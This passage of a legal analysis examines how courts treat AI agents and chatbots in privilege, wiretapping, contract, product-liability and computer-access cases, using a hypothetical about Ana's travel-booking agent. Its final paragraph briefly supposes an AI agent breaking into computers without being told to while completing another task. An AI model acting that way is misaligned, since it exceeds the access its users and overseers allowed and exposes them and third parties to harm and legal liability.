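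If the detective gets a warrant, the next question is how much he may take. He might have probable cause to look at one hotel booking, but that would not justify copying every email the AI agent had opened while looking for travel dates. A judge could limit the warrant to the booking and the hours the agent spent on it. Ana may not be able to ask for that limit in time, because the Act does not require the government to notify a customer when it uses a warrant to get the contents of her account.

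The detective could also ask the hotel for the letter. Ana could argue that she never chose to send it, and that software acting against her wishes cannot give up her rights. That argument has some support in *Stoner*, but the clerk in that case let police into a room that was still the guest's, whereas the hotel here has its own copy of the letter. If the hotel is willing to hand that copy over, the detective does not need consent from Ana or her provider.

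## Privilege and wiretapping cases that had to choose a label

A warrant would let the detective read most of Ana's records, but it would not normally let prosecutors use what she had told her lawyer in confidence. That material is privileged, but people can lose the privilege by sharing it. In 2026 American judges began deciding whether using AI counts as sharing, and some of them had to classify the software to do so. Judges in California had already faced a similar question about companies whose software listens in on other businesses' calls.

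### Privilege, work product and waiver

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A court generally cannot make either of them reveal what they said. The client usually waives, or gives up, the privilege if she voluntarily tells an outsider what they said.

Work product is what someone prepares for a lawsuit, such as a draft argument or notes on a witness. An opponent ordinarily can't demand it, but a court may order some of it disclosed if the opponent badly needs it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere. This protection is harder to waive than privilege. Someone who shows her trial notes to a friend keeps the protection unless the notes are likely to reach her opponent.

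If an AI company counts as an outsider, a person who gives it her lawyer's letter may lose the privilege in the letter, while her own trial notes stay protected. Several of the 2026 rulings that seem to conflict concerned different protections.

### Heppner's 31 documents

In November 2025 the FBI arrested Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. The FBI searched his home under a warrant and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Heppner had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence after learning he was a target of the investigation. He had typed in some information from his lawyers and later gave them the results, but they had not told him to use Claude. His lawyers did not challenge the warrant, so the only dispute was whether prosecutors could read the documents.

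In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, rejected both protections. He thought the documents lacked at least two of the three elements of attorney-client privilege, and perhaps all three. They were not communications between a client and a lawyer, because Claude is not a lawyer. He considered that enough to defeat the privilege claim, but continued his analysis.

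Rakoff also held that the exchanges were not confidential. Under the privacy policy that Claude's users accept, Anthropic collected their prompts and Claude's answers, trained Claude on them, and could disclose them to third parties including "governmental regulatory authorities". He cited Judge Stein's similar view of ChatGPT conversations in the newspapers' suit against OpenAI.

Rakoff found it a closer call whether Heppner had met the remaining element, the purpose of getting legal advice. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. Because Heppner had done so on his own initiative, Rakoff asked instead whether he wanted legal advice from Claude. Prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it had replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. That reply is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, because it only shows how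 Claude responds to the question. A man who asks a chatbot to outline his defence to a fraud charge is looking for something very like legal advice.

Some commentators had compared typing into Claude with typing into an online word processor. Rakoff answered that using a word processor isn't privileged either, and that calling Claude ordinary software only hurt Heppner's case, because recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks using software can create a privilege, but it leaves open whether using software can destroy an existing one. Few people would say that a client who types up her lawyer's advice in an online document has waived her privilege, even though she has no privileged relationship with Google.

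Heppner had the same problem with the information he had learned from his lawyers. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with "Claude and Anthropic", as he would have by sharing it with any other third party. The footnote names the software and the company together, so Rakoff did not have to decide which of them was the third party.

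### If the lawyer had told him to use it

Rakoff left open whether privilege could apply if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. The idea comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a law firm's accountant had refused to tell a grand jury about a client's affairs. The Second Circuit held that privilege can cover what a client tells an accountant in confidence if the purpose is to help the lawyer give legal advice, but not if the client wants the accountant's own advice. Judge Henry Friendly compared the accountant to an interpreter between a lawyer and a client who speak different languages.

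Lillian Couch, the restaurant owner who lost her case over her tax records, had hired her accountant herself. The *Kovel* rule protects a helper's conversations only because a lawyer is using the helper. Applied to AI, the rule would treat the software like a human assistant without requiring anyone to decide that software can consent, owe loyalty or be a legal agent.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, find the opinion inconsistent on this point because Rakoff treats Claude as software when he discusses professional relationships, as a third party when he discusses confidentiality, and as a possible human-like helper when he discusses *Kovel*. Some of these treatments can be reconciled, since under *Kovel* the trusting relationship is still between client and lawyer. The privacy policy is harder to reconcile, because Anthropic would have collected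 the same data under the same policy if a lawyer had told Heppner to log in. If the policy alone destroyed confidentiality, a lawyer's instruction could not have restored it unless the lawyer had also chosen a version of the service with stricter terms.

### "Tools, not persons"

On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination. The company demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit and argued that she had waived any protection by using ChatGPT.

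In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand. The request came after the deadline, and he thought the material barely relevant, if at all. It was also work product, a protection that a person without a lawyer can claim for herself. He rejected the argument that Warner had waived this protection, calling ChatGPT and similar software "tools, not persons". He did not think it mattered that people at the company behind ChatGPT might have access. He accepted Warner's argument that Gilbarco's theory would eliminate work-product protection wherever people draft with modern software. He also refused to give Warner two of Gilbarco's internal investigation reports, remarking that each side wanted to see the other's thinking while hiding its own.

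Patti could have called ChatGPT a person and reached the same result, although the law firm Paul, Weiss considers the word "tools" important to the outcome. He had already explained that a party waives work product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. OpenAI was not Warner's adversary, and a human friend who read her drafts would not have been one either.

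A federal court in Colorado did almost exactly that in *Morgan v. V2X* (2026). Archie Morgan, also suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer, had used AI to review evidence. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) quotes the court as accepting that AI use "technically 'discloses' information to a third party". The court protected Morgan's work anyway, because the information was very unlikely to reach his opponent without a legal order.

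Morgan still had to name the AI tool he had used, because the name would not reveal his strategy and V2X wanted to know where its confidential documents had gone. The court also barred both sides from putting confidential documents into mainstream AI services unless the provider's contract forbade training on them, limited disclosure and allowed deletion. A third party's copy of Morgan's own thoughts did no harm, but the court wanted to know what a third party could do with a copy of his opponent's secrets.

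### What the later rulings turned on

Later judges have mostly disagreed about whose preparation the work-product rule protects:

| Case (2026) | Who used the AI | Whose preparation the rule protects, in the judge's view | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal court, New York | A criminal defendant who had lawyers but acted alone | A lawyer's, or work done at a lawyer's request | No |
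| *Warner*, federal court, Michigan | A plaintiff without a lawyer | A party's own | Yes |
| *Morgan*, federal court, Colorado | A plaintiff without a lawyer | A party's own | Yes, except the tool's name |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court | A non-lawyer on the side of a company with lawyers | A party's own | Mostly |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, state court, New York | A defendant without a lawyer | A party's own | Yes |
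| *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, Massachusetts | The girlfriend of a plaintiff who had a lawyer | Work done at a lawyer's direction | No |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, federal court, Florida | A defendant | A party's own | Possibly, document by document |

The federal civil rule covers material prepared "by or for" a party, but it does not apply to criminal cases such as Heppner's. The Second Circuit's older formula covers material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", and Langan and colleagues point out that a trial judge in New York has to follow it. Heppner would probably have lost on work product even if he had written the reports by hand.

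In *Tate*, the person using AI benefited from the wording of the Texas rule, which protects material prepared "by or for a party". Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* explains that the judge did not follow *Heppner* because it had interpreted a different rule. The judge shielded the ChatGPT conversations but ordered the plaintiff to disclose which of the other side's documents had gone into them. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first ruling of its kind in an ordinary commercial dispute between parties with lawyers.

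*Shealy* is harder to defend. The plaintiff, in a dispute over a $2 million loan, emailed the loan papers to his girlfriend to run through ChatGPT, and she sent back a draft letter and other documents. Berkman (2026), in *Massachusetts court rejects work product protection for AI documents by girlfriend*, reports that the judge followed *Heppner* because no lawyer had directed the work. The judge did not rely on the girlfriend being a third party. Instead, the judge applied a requirement from a criminal case to a civil one, although the Massachusetts civil rule, like the federal one, covers what a party prepares as well as what a lawyer does. A federal judge in Florida reached the better result in October. According to a tracker kept by the law firm Crowell (2026), that judge held that the federal rule can protect AI-assisted work even if no lawyer asked for it, but the defendant must show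 that each document was prepared for litigation.

Lee and colleagues see differing circumstances more than a real split, and they are right about most of the outcomes. But *Shealy* and *Fontainebleau* do conflict on whether a lawyer must be involved, and courts also disagree about confidentiality. Rakoff thought Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality because of the privacy policy. The *Morgan* court knew that AI companies collect and store what users type and still called it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy. Justice Rhonda Fischer quoted that passage with approval in *Assini v Hayward* (2026) when she quashed the plaintiffs' subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented man's prompts, uploads and outputs. The plaintiffs might have had trouble getting these from him directly.

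Some litigants have gone further and tried to treat the software as their lawyer. *AI Discovery*, Charlotin's database of such rulings, lists a Michigan case in which a woman suing Delta Air Lines consulted ChatGPT while answering questions under oath. When asked what she was typing, she claimed attorney-client privilege, although she had no attorney. The court rejected the claim and told her to answer without help from any AI or person.

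### The argument over confidentiality

Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that builds AI for courts, argue that Rakoff mistook a machine for someone Heppner was talking to. As Langan and colleagues summarise their article, a client should lose the privilege only if the technology creates the same dangers as a human confidant, who might testify, have to hand over what he knows, or choose to tell others. Claude cannot choose to tell others, so in their view typing to it is no more a disclosure than saving a file in the cloud.

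They are right about Claude, but a court can order Anthropic to produce whatever it has kept, and Anthropic can sometimes choose to disclose things itself. The subpoena in *Assini* sought this kind of record. Their test should therefore depend on what the provider keeps and who may see it, rather than on what the software can do.

Langan and colleagues instead point to the risk of leaks through training. Researchers have got language models to reproduce parts of their training text, so if a user's messages were used for training, they could in theory reappear in an answer to a stranger. Langan and colleagues also suggest that a system with memory across conversations can recall what it was told much as a person might. They concede that the risk of a leak through training may be small enough to be reasonable.

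The risk that a model will reveal what a client said in a single conversation is probably small. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* distinguishes training a model, using it to answer a question and keeping a log of the exchange. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and a client's account of her legal troubles would normally appear once. Answering a question does not change the model. The log, however, can hold the client's exact words under her name. Anthropic may keep consumers' conversations for up to five years if they do not opt out of training, but it offers some business customers a service that discards their inputs immediately.

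This is a more useful way to think about confidentiality than asking whether AI is a third party. It would also have helped a British tribunal avoid two errors in November 2025. The tribunal said that putting client letters into a tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege, but typing something into ChatGPT does not publish it. Charlotin quotes the tribunal as adding that "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot do not carry the same risk, but whether a company releases a model's code has little bearing on who can read its customers' chats.

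Curl and Kshirsagar agree with Rakoff's result but think he should have stopped after finding that Claude was not a lawyer. Google's and Microsoft's ordinary office software has terms similar to Anthropic's, so Rakoff's reasoning could apply to any document a client writes online. A defendant who speaks little English might also lose the privilege by using an AI translator to talk to his lawyer, while a richer defendant with a human interpreter would keep it. Curl and Kshirsagar would ask whether the client made the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged conversations, and whether he took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

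They support this with *Maher*, in which Google's terms did not end a user's privacy in his email. The comparison is imperfect because Maher was resisting a search without a warrant, whereas a client claiming privilege wants to keep relevant evidence out of a case altogether, and courts have good reason to require more from the client. The New York City Bar Association also accepts that AI works on the substance of what people type in a way that email services do not. Still, a privacy policy that truthfully mentions subpoenas is poor evidence that a client meant to give up a secret, because every company, including the law firm's own email provider, has to obey a valid subpoena.

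Paying for a more private service would address only the confidentiality ground in *Heppner*. Bloomberg Government observes that the other two grounds would still apply to an employee using a company's secure AI service, because the software still would not be a lawyer.

### Access as submission

In these cases, a person typed or uploaded something, but an AI agent can open files without anyone selecting them. This raises the question of when the user has shared them. Kansas magistrate judge Jennifer Wieland faced a version of this question on 2 December 2026 in *Airbnb v. Tillman*.

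Alan Tillman was defending himself without a lawyer in a trademark suit involving Airbnb. A protective order limited what each side could do with the other's confidential documents. Anyone who "intends to submit" those documents to an AI tool first had to certify certain safeguards, including that the documents could be deleted from the tool. Tillman kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive and gave OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, access to the folder. He told Airbnb's lawyers that "nothing has been uploaded."

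According to Robinson (2026) in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, Wieland ruled that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them. Tillman had admitted that the software examined an expert's report, and had said that he could erase his own copies but could not vouch for the provider's storage and backups. Wieland barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay some of the company's legal costs, but she refused to ban AI from the case or strike out his AI-assisted filings.

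This is a sensible reading of an order meant to stop leaks, because once the software has read a document, it is too late to ask whether the provider can delete it. But it would be a harsh rule about waiver. Suppose Ana's inbox contains emails from a lawyer about her lease. If a judge combined Wieland's idea of submission with Rakoff's footnote, Ana would have waived privilege in all of those emails, even the ones her AI agent never opened, by connecting the inbox to the agent. Wieland's ruling does not require this, since she was interpreting one phrase in one order. Another judge should not combine the two either, because Ana gave the agent access to book a hotel and did not choose to tell anyone about her lease.

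If the AI agent emails the lawyer's advice to the hotel, the staff may read it, and Ana can no longer say that it stayed inside a machine. She would have to argue that she never voluntarily disclosed it and that giving the software such wide access was not careless. A court that simply treated the software as her tool might count the email as hers. She could then lose the privilege against everyone else, even though the same label would protect it against the provider.

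### The pizza order and the tape recorder

Wiretap law protects the other person in a conversation. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, forbids reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without every party's consent. It applies if someone sends or receives the communication in California, and victims can sue for $5,000 per violation. Federal wiretap law usually requires only one party's consent, so plaintiffs tend to prefer the California statute.

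This provision does not treat a party to a conversation as an eavesdropper on it. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a California appeals court held that a man who taped his own telephone call had not violated the provision, because "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation". But a party may not bring in a hidden listener. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a wife had someone listen on an extension telephone to her call with her husband. The California Supreme Court distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from sending it live to an unannounced second listener, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device".

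Businesses now often use an outside vendor's software to record or answer their customers. If the vendor is like the tape recorder in *Rogers*, the customer is dealing only with the business. If it is like the listener in *Ribas*, the vendor has broken the law, and the business may have too by helping it. Federal trial judges in California have developed two tests for deciding which comparison fits.

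The outcome in *Graham v. Noom* (2021) depended on what the vendor did with the data. Noom, a diet company, used FullStory's software to record visitors' clicks and keystrokes on its website. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the wiretapping claim because the plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the recordings for its own purposes. She treated FullStory as an extension of Noom because it had supplied a tool that let Noom study its own customers.

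In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), an insurance website had used software from ActiveProspect to record what visitors entered into a form. Judge Charles Breyer held that a vendor is a third party if it is capable of using the recordings for its own ends, whether or not it has. He reasoned that one clause of the statute forbids learning the contents of a message and a separate clause forbids using them, so a plaintiff suing under the first should not have to prove use. He still dismissed Javier's claim because it was filed too late. Two weeks earlier, in *Williams v. What If Holdings*, Judge William Alsup had dismissed a claim about the same vendor's recording software, which he considered a tool.

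Courts have since applied the capability test to AI that listens and speaks. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), the plaintiffs had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu, which used a Google product to transcribe calls and suggest answers to their staff. Google's terms said that it would not train its models on this data without its business customer's permission. Judge Rita Lin still let the case go ahead because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its models. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a woman telephoned Domino's to order a pizza, and ConverseNow's AI voice assistant took her name, address and card number. Judge Susan Illston applied the capability test and let the woman sue ConverseNow. Taylor had also alleged that ConverseNow used customers' calls to improve its products, so her claim might have survived Beeler's test as well.

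These were early rulings in which the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Breyer's test fits the words of the statute better, and it doesn't require customers to know what happens inside a vendor's servers before they sue. But almost any company that holds data is technically able to misuse it, so if a contract forbidding such use makes no difference, the test will treat nearly every hosted service as an eavesdropper. The better version would count a firm contractual ban, backed by prompt deletion, as a limit on what the vendor can do. The *Morgan* court required something close to this before anyone could put confidential documents into an AI service.

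The capability test also resembles the reasoning in *Smith*, where it was enough that the telephone company could have recorded the number. But third-party status took away the caller's protection in *Smith*, while it gave the caller a claim in *Taylor*. A judge who carried the label from one field into the other could harm the person the rule was meant to protect.

### When Ana's AI agent telephones the hotel

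Suppose Ana's AI agent calls the hotel in California to negotiate a refund, and the provider's servers transcribe the call. The hotel clerk is in the same position as the woman who ordered the pizza. Under Beeler's test, the software counts as part of Ana's side of the call if the provider uses the transcript only to get Ana's refund. Under Breyer's test, the provider is a third party if it can train its models on the clerk's words, even if it never does. Ana might then face a claim that she helped the provider eavesdrop.

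The provider could reply that nobody was overheard. In *Ribas*, a hidden third person listened to two people talking, but here the clerk was speaking to the software and knew that it, or whoever he took it to be, could hear him. That is a reasonable objection to calling the software an eavesdropper, but it is a weaker defence for the provider, because the clerk may not know that a company is keeping what he says. *Taylor* favours the clerk, since the AI assistant in that case also took the order.

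Even if the software counts as Ana's tape recorder, she may need the clerk's permission to record. Another section of the California statute forbids recording a confidential call without everyone's consent, and it applies to the people on the call as well as to outsiders. A call is confidential if someone on it reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. The safest course is for the AI agent to begin by saying that it is an AI, that it is calling for Ana and that a named company will record and may reuse the conversation. A clerk who then continues the call has probably consented.

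Negotiating by email reduces the risk, because the statute covers learning a message's contents while it is in transit. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against a woman whose data had gone from a clinic's website to Meta, because Meta had not read it in transit. An AI agent that opens the hotel's reply after it has reached Ana's inbox looks safer still. On a phone call, the agent has to process the clerk's words as he speaks them. If the hotel also uses an AI voice assistant, two providers may have transcripts, and Ana could have the same complaint about the hotel's provider that the clerk would have about hers.

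## When an AI agent is treated as a tool

An AI agent that the law treats as a tool cannot owe money or pay for an injury, so its user or the company that supplies it must answer for what it does. Calling the agent a tool does not determine which of them is responsible. Under contract law, it is usually the user, because the counterparty thought it was dealing with the user. If the software injures someone, the user and the supplier may both have to pay, for different reasons.

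### Contracts that no person reads

US lawmakers dealt with part of this problem in the 1990s, when companies had begun to let their computers place orders with one another. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls a program an "electronic agent" if someone uses it to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent, and the drafters' official comments describe it as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters also foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and thought courts could then read the definition to include them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* accepts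 that the Act applies to purchases by today's AI agents.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. A person can also form one with somebody else's electronic agent, as most people do when they shop online. The section removes the objection that no human being agreed to the particular deal, but it doesn't settle who the parties to the deal are. A court would decide that under section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comments extend this to the acts of the person's electronic agent.

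The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers interstate commerce, also stops courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it. But this rule applies only if the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Congress left courts to decide attribution under other law.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, published by the United Nations' trade law commission in 2024, lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", and that person cannot avoid this solely because the outcome was "unexpected". Article 8 makes an exception. The counterparty may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known,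 that the user did not expect it. A model law is not binding until a country enacts it, but this one shows where the drafters thought the risk should lie.

### Whether Ana owes the $900

These rules favour the hotel. Its website received a booking in Ana's name with her card details, and the hotel had no notice of her $400 limit. American courts generally judge agreement by what people communicate rather than what they privately want. A court that treated the AI agent as Ana's tool would therefore probably hold her to the booking.

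If she had clicked on the wrong room herself, section 10 of the uniform Act might have helped her. It lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, someone could use it after typing 11 rooms instead of one on a website with no confirmation page. She must promptly tell the other party, follow reasonable instructions about returning what she received, and take no benefit from the transaction. A business cannot remove this right in its terms.

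Ana's case fits the section badly because she gave a correct instruction and the software made the error. The hotel's website probably also displayed the price and the cancellation terms before payment. A court that treats the software as Ana's tool could easily count this as her chance to correct the booking, though that seems harsh when she never saw the page.

Ana might argue instead, more accurately, that the electronic agent she dealt with was the provider's and that it gave her no chance to stop the payment. But section 10 releases an individual from a record that the electronic agent's owner received, and the hotel received the booking. So the section might help her against the provider, but not against the hotel.

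She would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. When only one party was mistaken, courts usually release that party only if the other had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. Ana's position would improve if the AI agent had emailed the hotel to ask for a refundable room at no more than $400, and the hotel's own software had then sold it the $900 room. (Whether her limit also restricted the AI agent's authority to bind her is a question for a court that treats it like a human agent.)

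If Ana has to pay the hotel, she will want to recover the extra $500 from the provider, but its terms of service probably limit that claim. Tort law isn't much help either, because US courts often refuse to let people recover purely financial losses through negligence or product liability. Treating the agent as a tool therefore makes it much easier for the hotel to recover from Ana than for Ana to recover from the company whose software misread her.

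### What the programmer knew

The law of mistake depends partly on what the other side knew, which is hard to apply when the other side was a program. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, in case market data ran short. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems left the exchange with very few orders. Quoine's software then automatically closed out some other customers' positions by buying ether for them from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

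Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made an obvious mistake about the price. No one at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the court, by four to one, looked at what the programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the fallback price to profit from another trader's mistake, so the trades stood. Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

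The majority's method suits programs like the one in that case, which always gave the same output for the same input. An AI agent built on a language model can respond to the same request in different ways, and no engineer wrote code that chose the $900 room. A court looking for the programmer's knowledge would find engineers at two companies who had never heard of Ana or the hotel. Mance's question is easier to apply because it does not require finding a programmer. A hotel manager reviewing the bookings the next morning would see nothing strange about a $900 room, but would see that a price of $90,000 was strange.

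### Careless users and defective products

Contract rules do little to help someone who made no contract. Suppose Ana is travelling with a friend, Ben, who is allergic to nuts. Her AI agent reads about the allergy in an email but tells the hotel's restaurant that neither guest has allergies, and Ben becomes seriously ill.

Ben could sue Ana for negligence, but he would have to show that a careful person would have checked the message or told the restaurant herself, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. His case would be stronger if Ana had turned off an approval step, or if the same product had garbled a message the month before. She does not have to pay simply because the software was her tool, just as a careful driver does not automatically pay when her brakes fail. Contract law is very different, because it may hold Ana to the booking no matter how careful she was.

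He could also sue the provider under product liability, which makes companies pay for injuries caused by their defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. American courts developed it for physical goods and have disagreed about whether it covers software, which can resemble a service or a publication.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the best-known AI case so far, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that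 the chatbots' output was speech under the First Amendment. She also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product.

In January 2026 the companies told the courts that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges don't have to follow.

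Conway's line between design and expression should be easier to draw for most AI agents than for a companion chatbot. If a provider's software can pay without comparing the price with the user's limit, that is a design fault. Ben's case is closer to the line, since a sentence in a message hurt him. But his complaint would be about the software's failure to carry a fact from one place to another, not about an idea.

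The European Union has legislated on the question that Conway had to decide for herself. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The maker of a defective component, which could be an AI model, may be liable along with the maker of the finished product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown it is likely.

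In Europe, Ben could use these rules but Ana could not. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of personal files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the extra $500, or a breach of privacy, such as the disclosure of the medical letter.

### Software that speaks for a company

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI-written search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected the defences that users can check the facts themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Unlike an ordinary list of search results, which points to what other people have written, a summary is new text from Google's own software. The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case had similarly held the airline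 as responsible for its chatbot's words as for any other part of its website.

Schneier, a security technologist, agrees with the German court. He argues that a company that would be liable for a human writer's errors should still be liable if it replaces the writer with software. He calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, given an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. The true number is probably lower, because not every search produces a summary. Even so, a company that publishes on that scale is much better able than its readers to reduce the errors.

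He also writes that AI agents should count as agents of whoever "deploys" them. That is easy to apply to Google and Air Canada, which used the software to speak to the public on their own behalf. It is less clear who deployed Ana's AI agent. If it told her that the $900 room was refundable, the provider's software was making a statement to the provider's customer, and under the German reasoning the provider would be responsible for it. The agent also emailed the restaurant about allergies on Ana's behalf, and the staff would have taken the email as hers. Calling the software a tool does not settle whether that email was Ana's statement, the provider's or both.

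### Who entered Amazon's computers

*Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026) concerned the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Judge Milan Smith read "whoever" as meaning a person, which ruled out the software, so the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether the user or the provider had accessed the computer. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarised the result by saying that an AI agent can't violate the hacking law but its user might.

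But Amazon had sued Perplexity, not the software. As a company, Perplexity counts as a person under the Act, and it can break into a computer by using a tool. So the court still had to decide whose tool the assistant was.

The Ninth Circuit's answer to whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers depended on how the data travelled. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the browser on the user's own computer fetches each page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, but they never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that sending instructions did not by itself mean that Perplexity had entered them. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung had suggested a different comparison at the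 hearing, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity goes in.

The choice mattered because Amazon had refused Perplexity access, while Amazon's customers had let the assistant into their accounts. The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, thought Amazon's refusal was decisive. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a rival social network had accessed Facebook with users' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises that case as holding that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their login details.

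The Ninth Circuit did not overrule *Power Ventures*. Smith pointed out that the judges in that case had assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook. Since he found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon, he did not decide whether Perplexity had permission. On his reading, the user is the one who needs permission, but he did not rule on whether Amazon's customers had it, because Amazon had not sued them.

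Smith worried that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, those customers might be guilty of helping it. He therefore applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. Yet under his own reading, the customer is the person who accesses the site, which explains the second half of Techdirt's headline.

The danger is probably small for someone who uses her own valid password. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. A customer who sends an AI agent to a site she is allowed to visit herself is in a similar position. Amazon can still ban AI agents in its terms of service and close her account if she ignores the ban. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or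 Intruder?* (2026) notes that Smith preserved that right in a footnote.

Amazon had also complained that the assistant might give its customers a worse shopping experience. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court thought that users who had chosen the assistant would blame it. That may be true, but blaming the assistant does not help customers recover any money.

The decision's weakness is its reliance on the route the data took. If Ana's AI agent ran on a virtual computer at its provider, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent does, the provider's machines would contact the hotel directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that such contact, or greater control by the company, could lead to the opposite result. Ana's request would be the same in either case, and she might not know which machine was carrying it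 out.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes that courts ask whose task the software was carrying out. They would presume that a provider shares its user's permission while its software carries out the user's task. The presumption would fail if the provider used the session for a project of its own. This test is better than one based on the location of a server, because it depends on what the user asked for. It would be harder to apply to a provider that completes a purchase for the user and also keeps screenshots to improve its product. Wu concedes that the website never sees the user's instruction, so it might have to sue before it could find out whose task it was.

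Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports. The judges refused in September, and the case has gone back to the trial court. In the earlier ruling, they had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

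### Harm that nobody intended

During the hearing in Amazon's case, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If it doesn't, an offence that requires intent can be proved only if a person had that intent. Such a person is easy to identify when a user tells an AI agent to break into a rival's computers, and much harder to identify when the agent breaks in without being told to, as a way of completing some other task.

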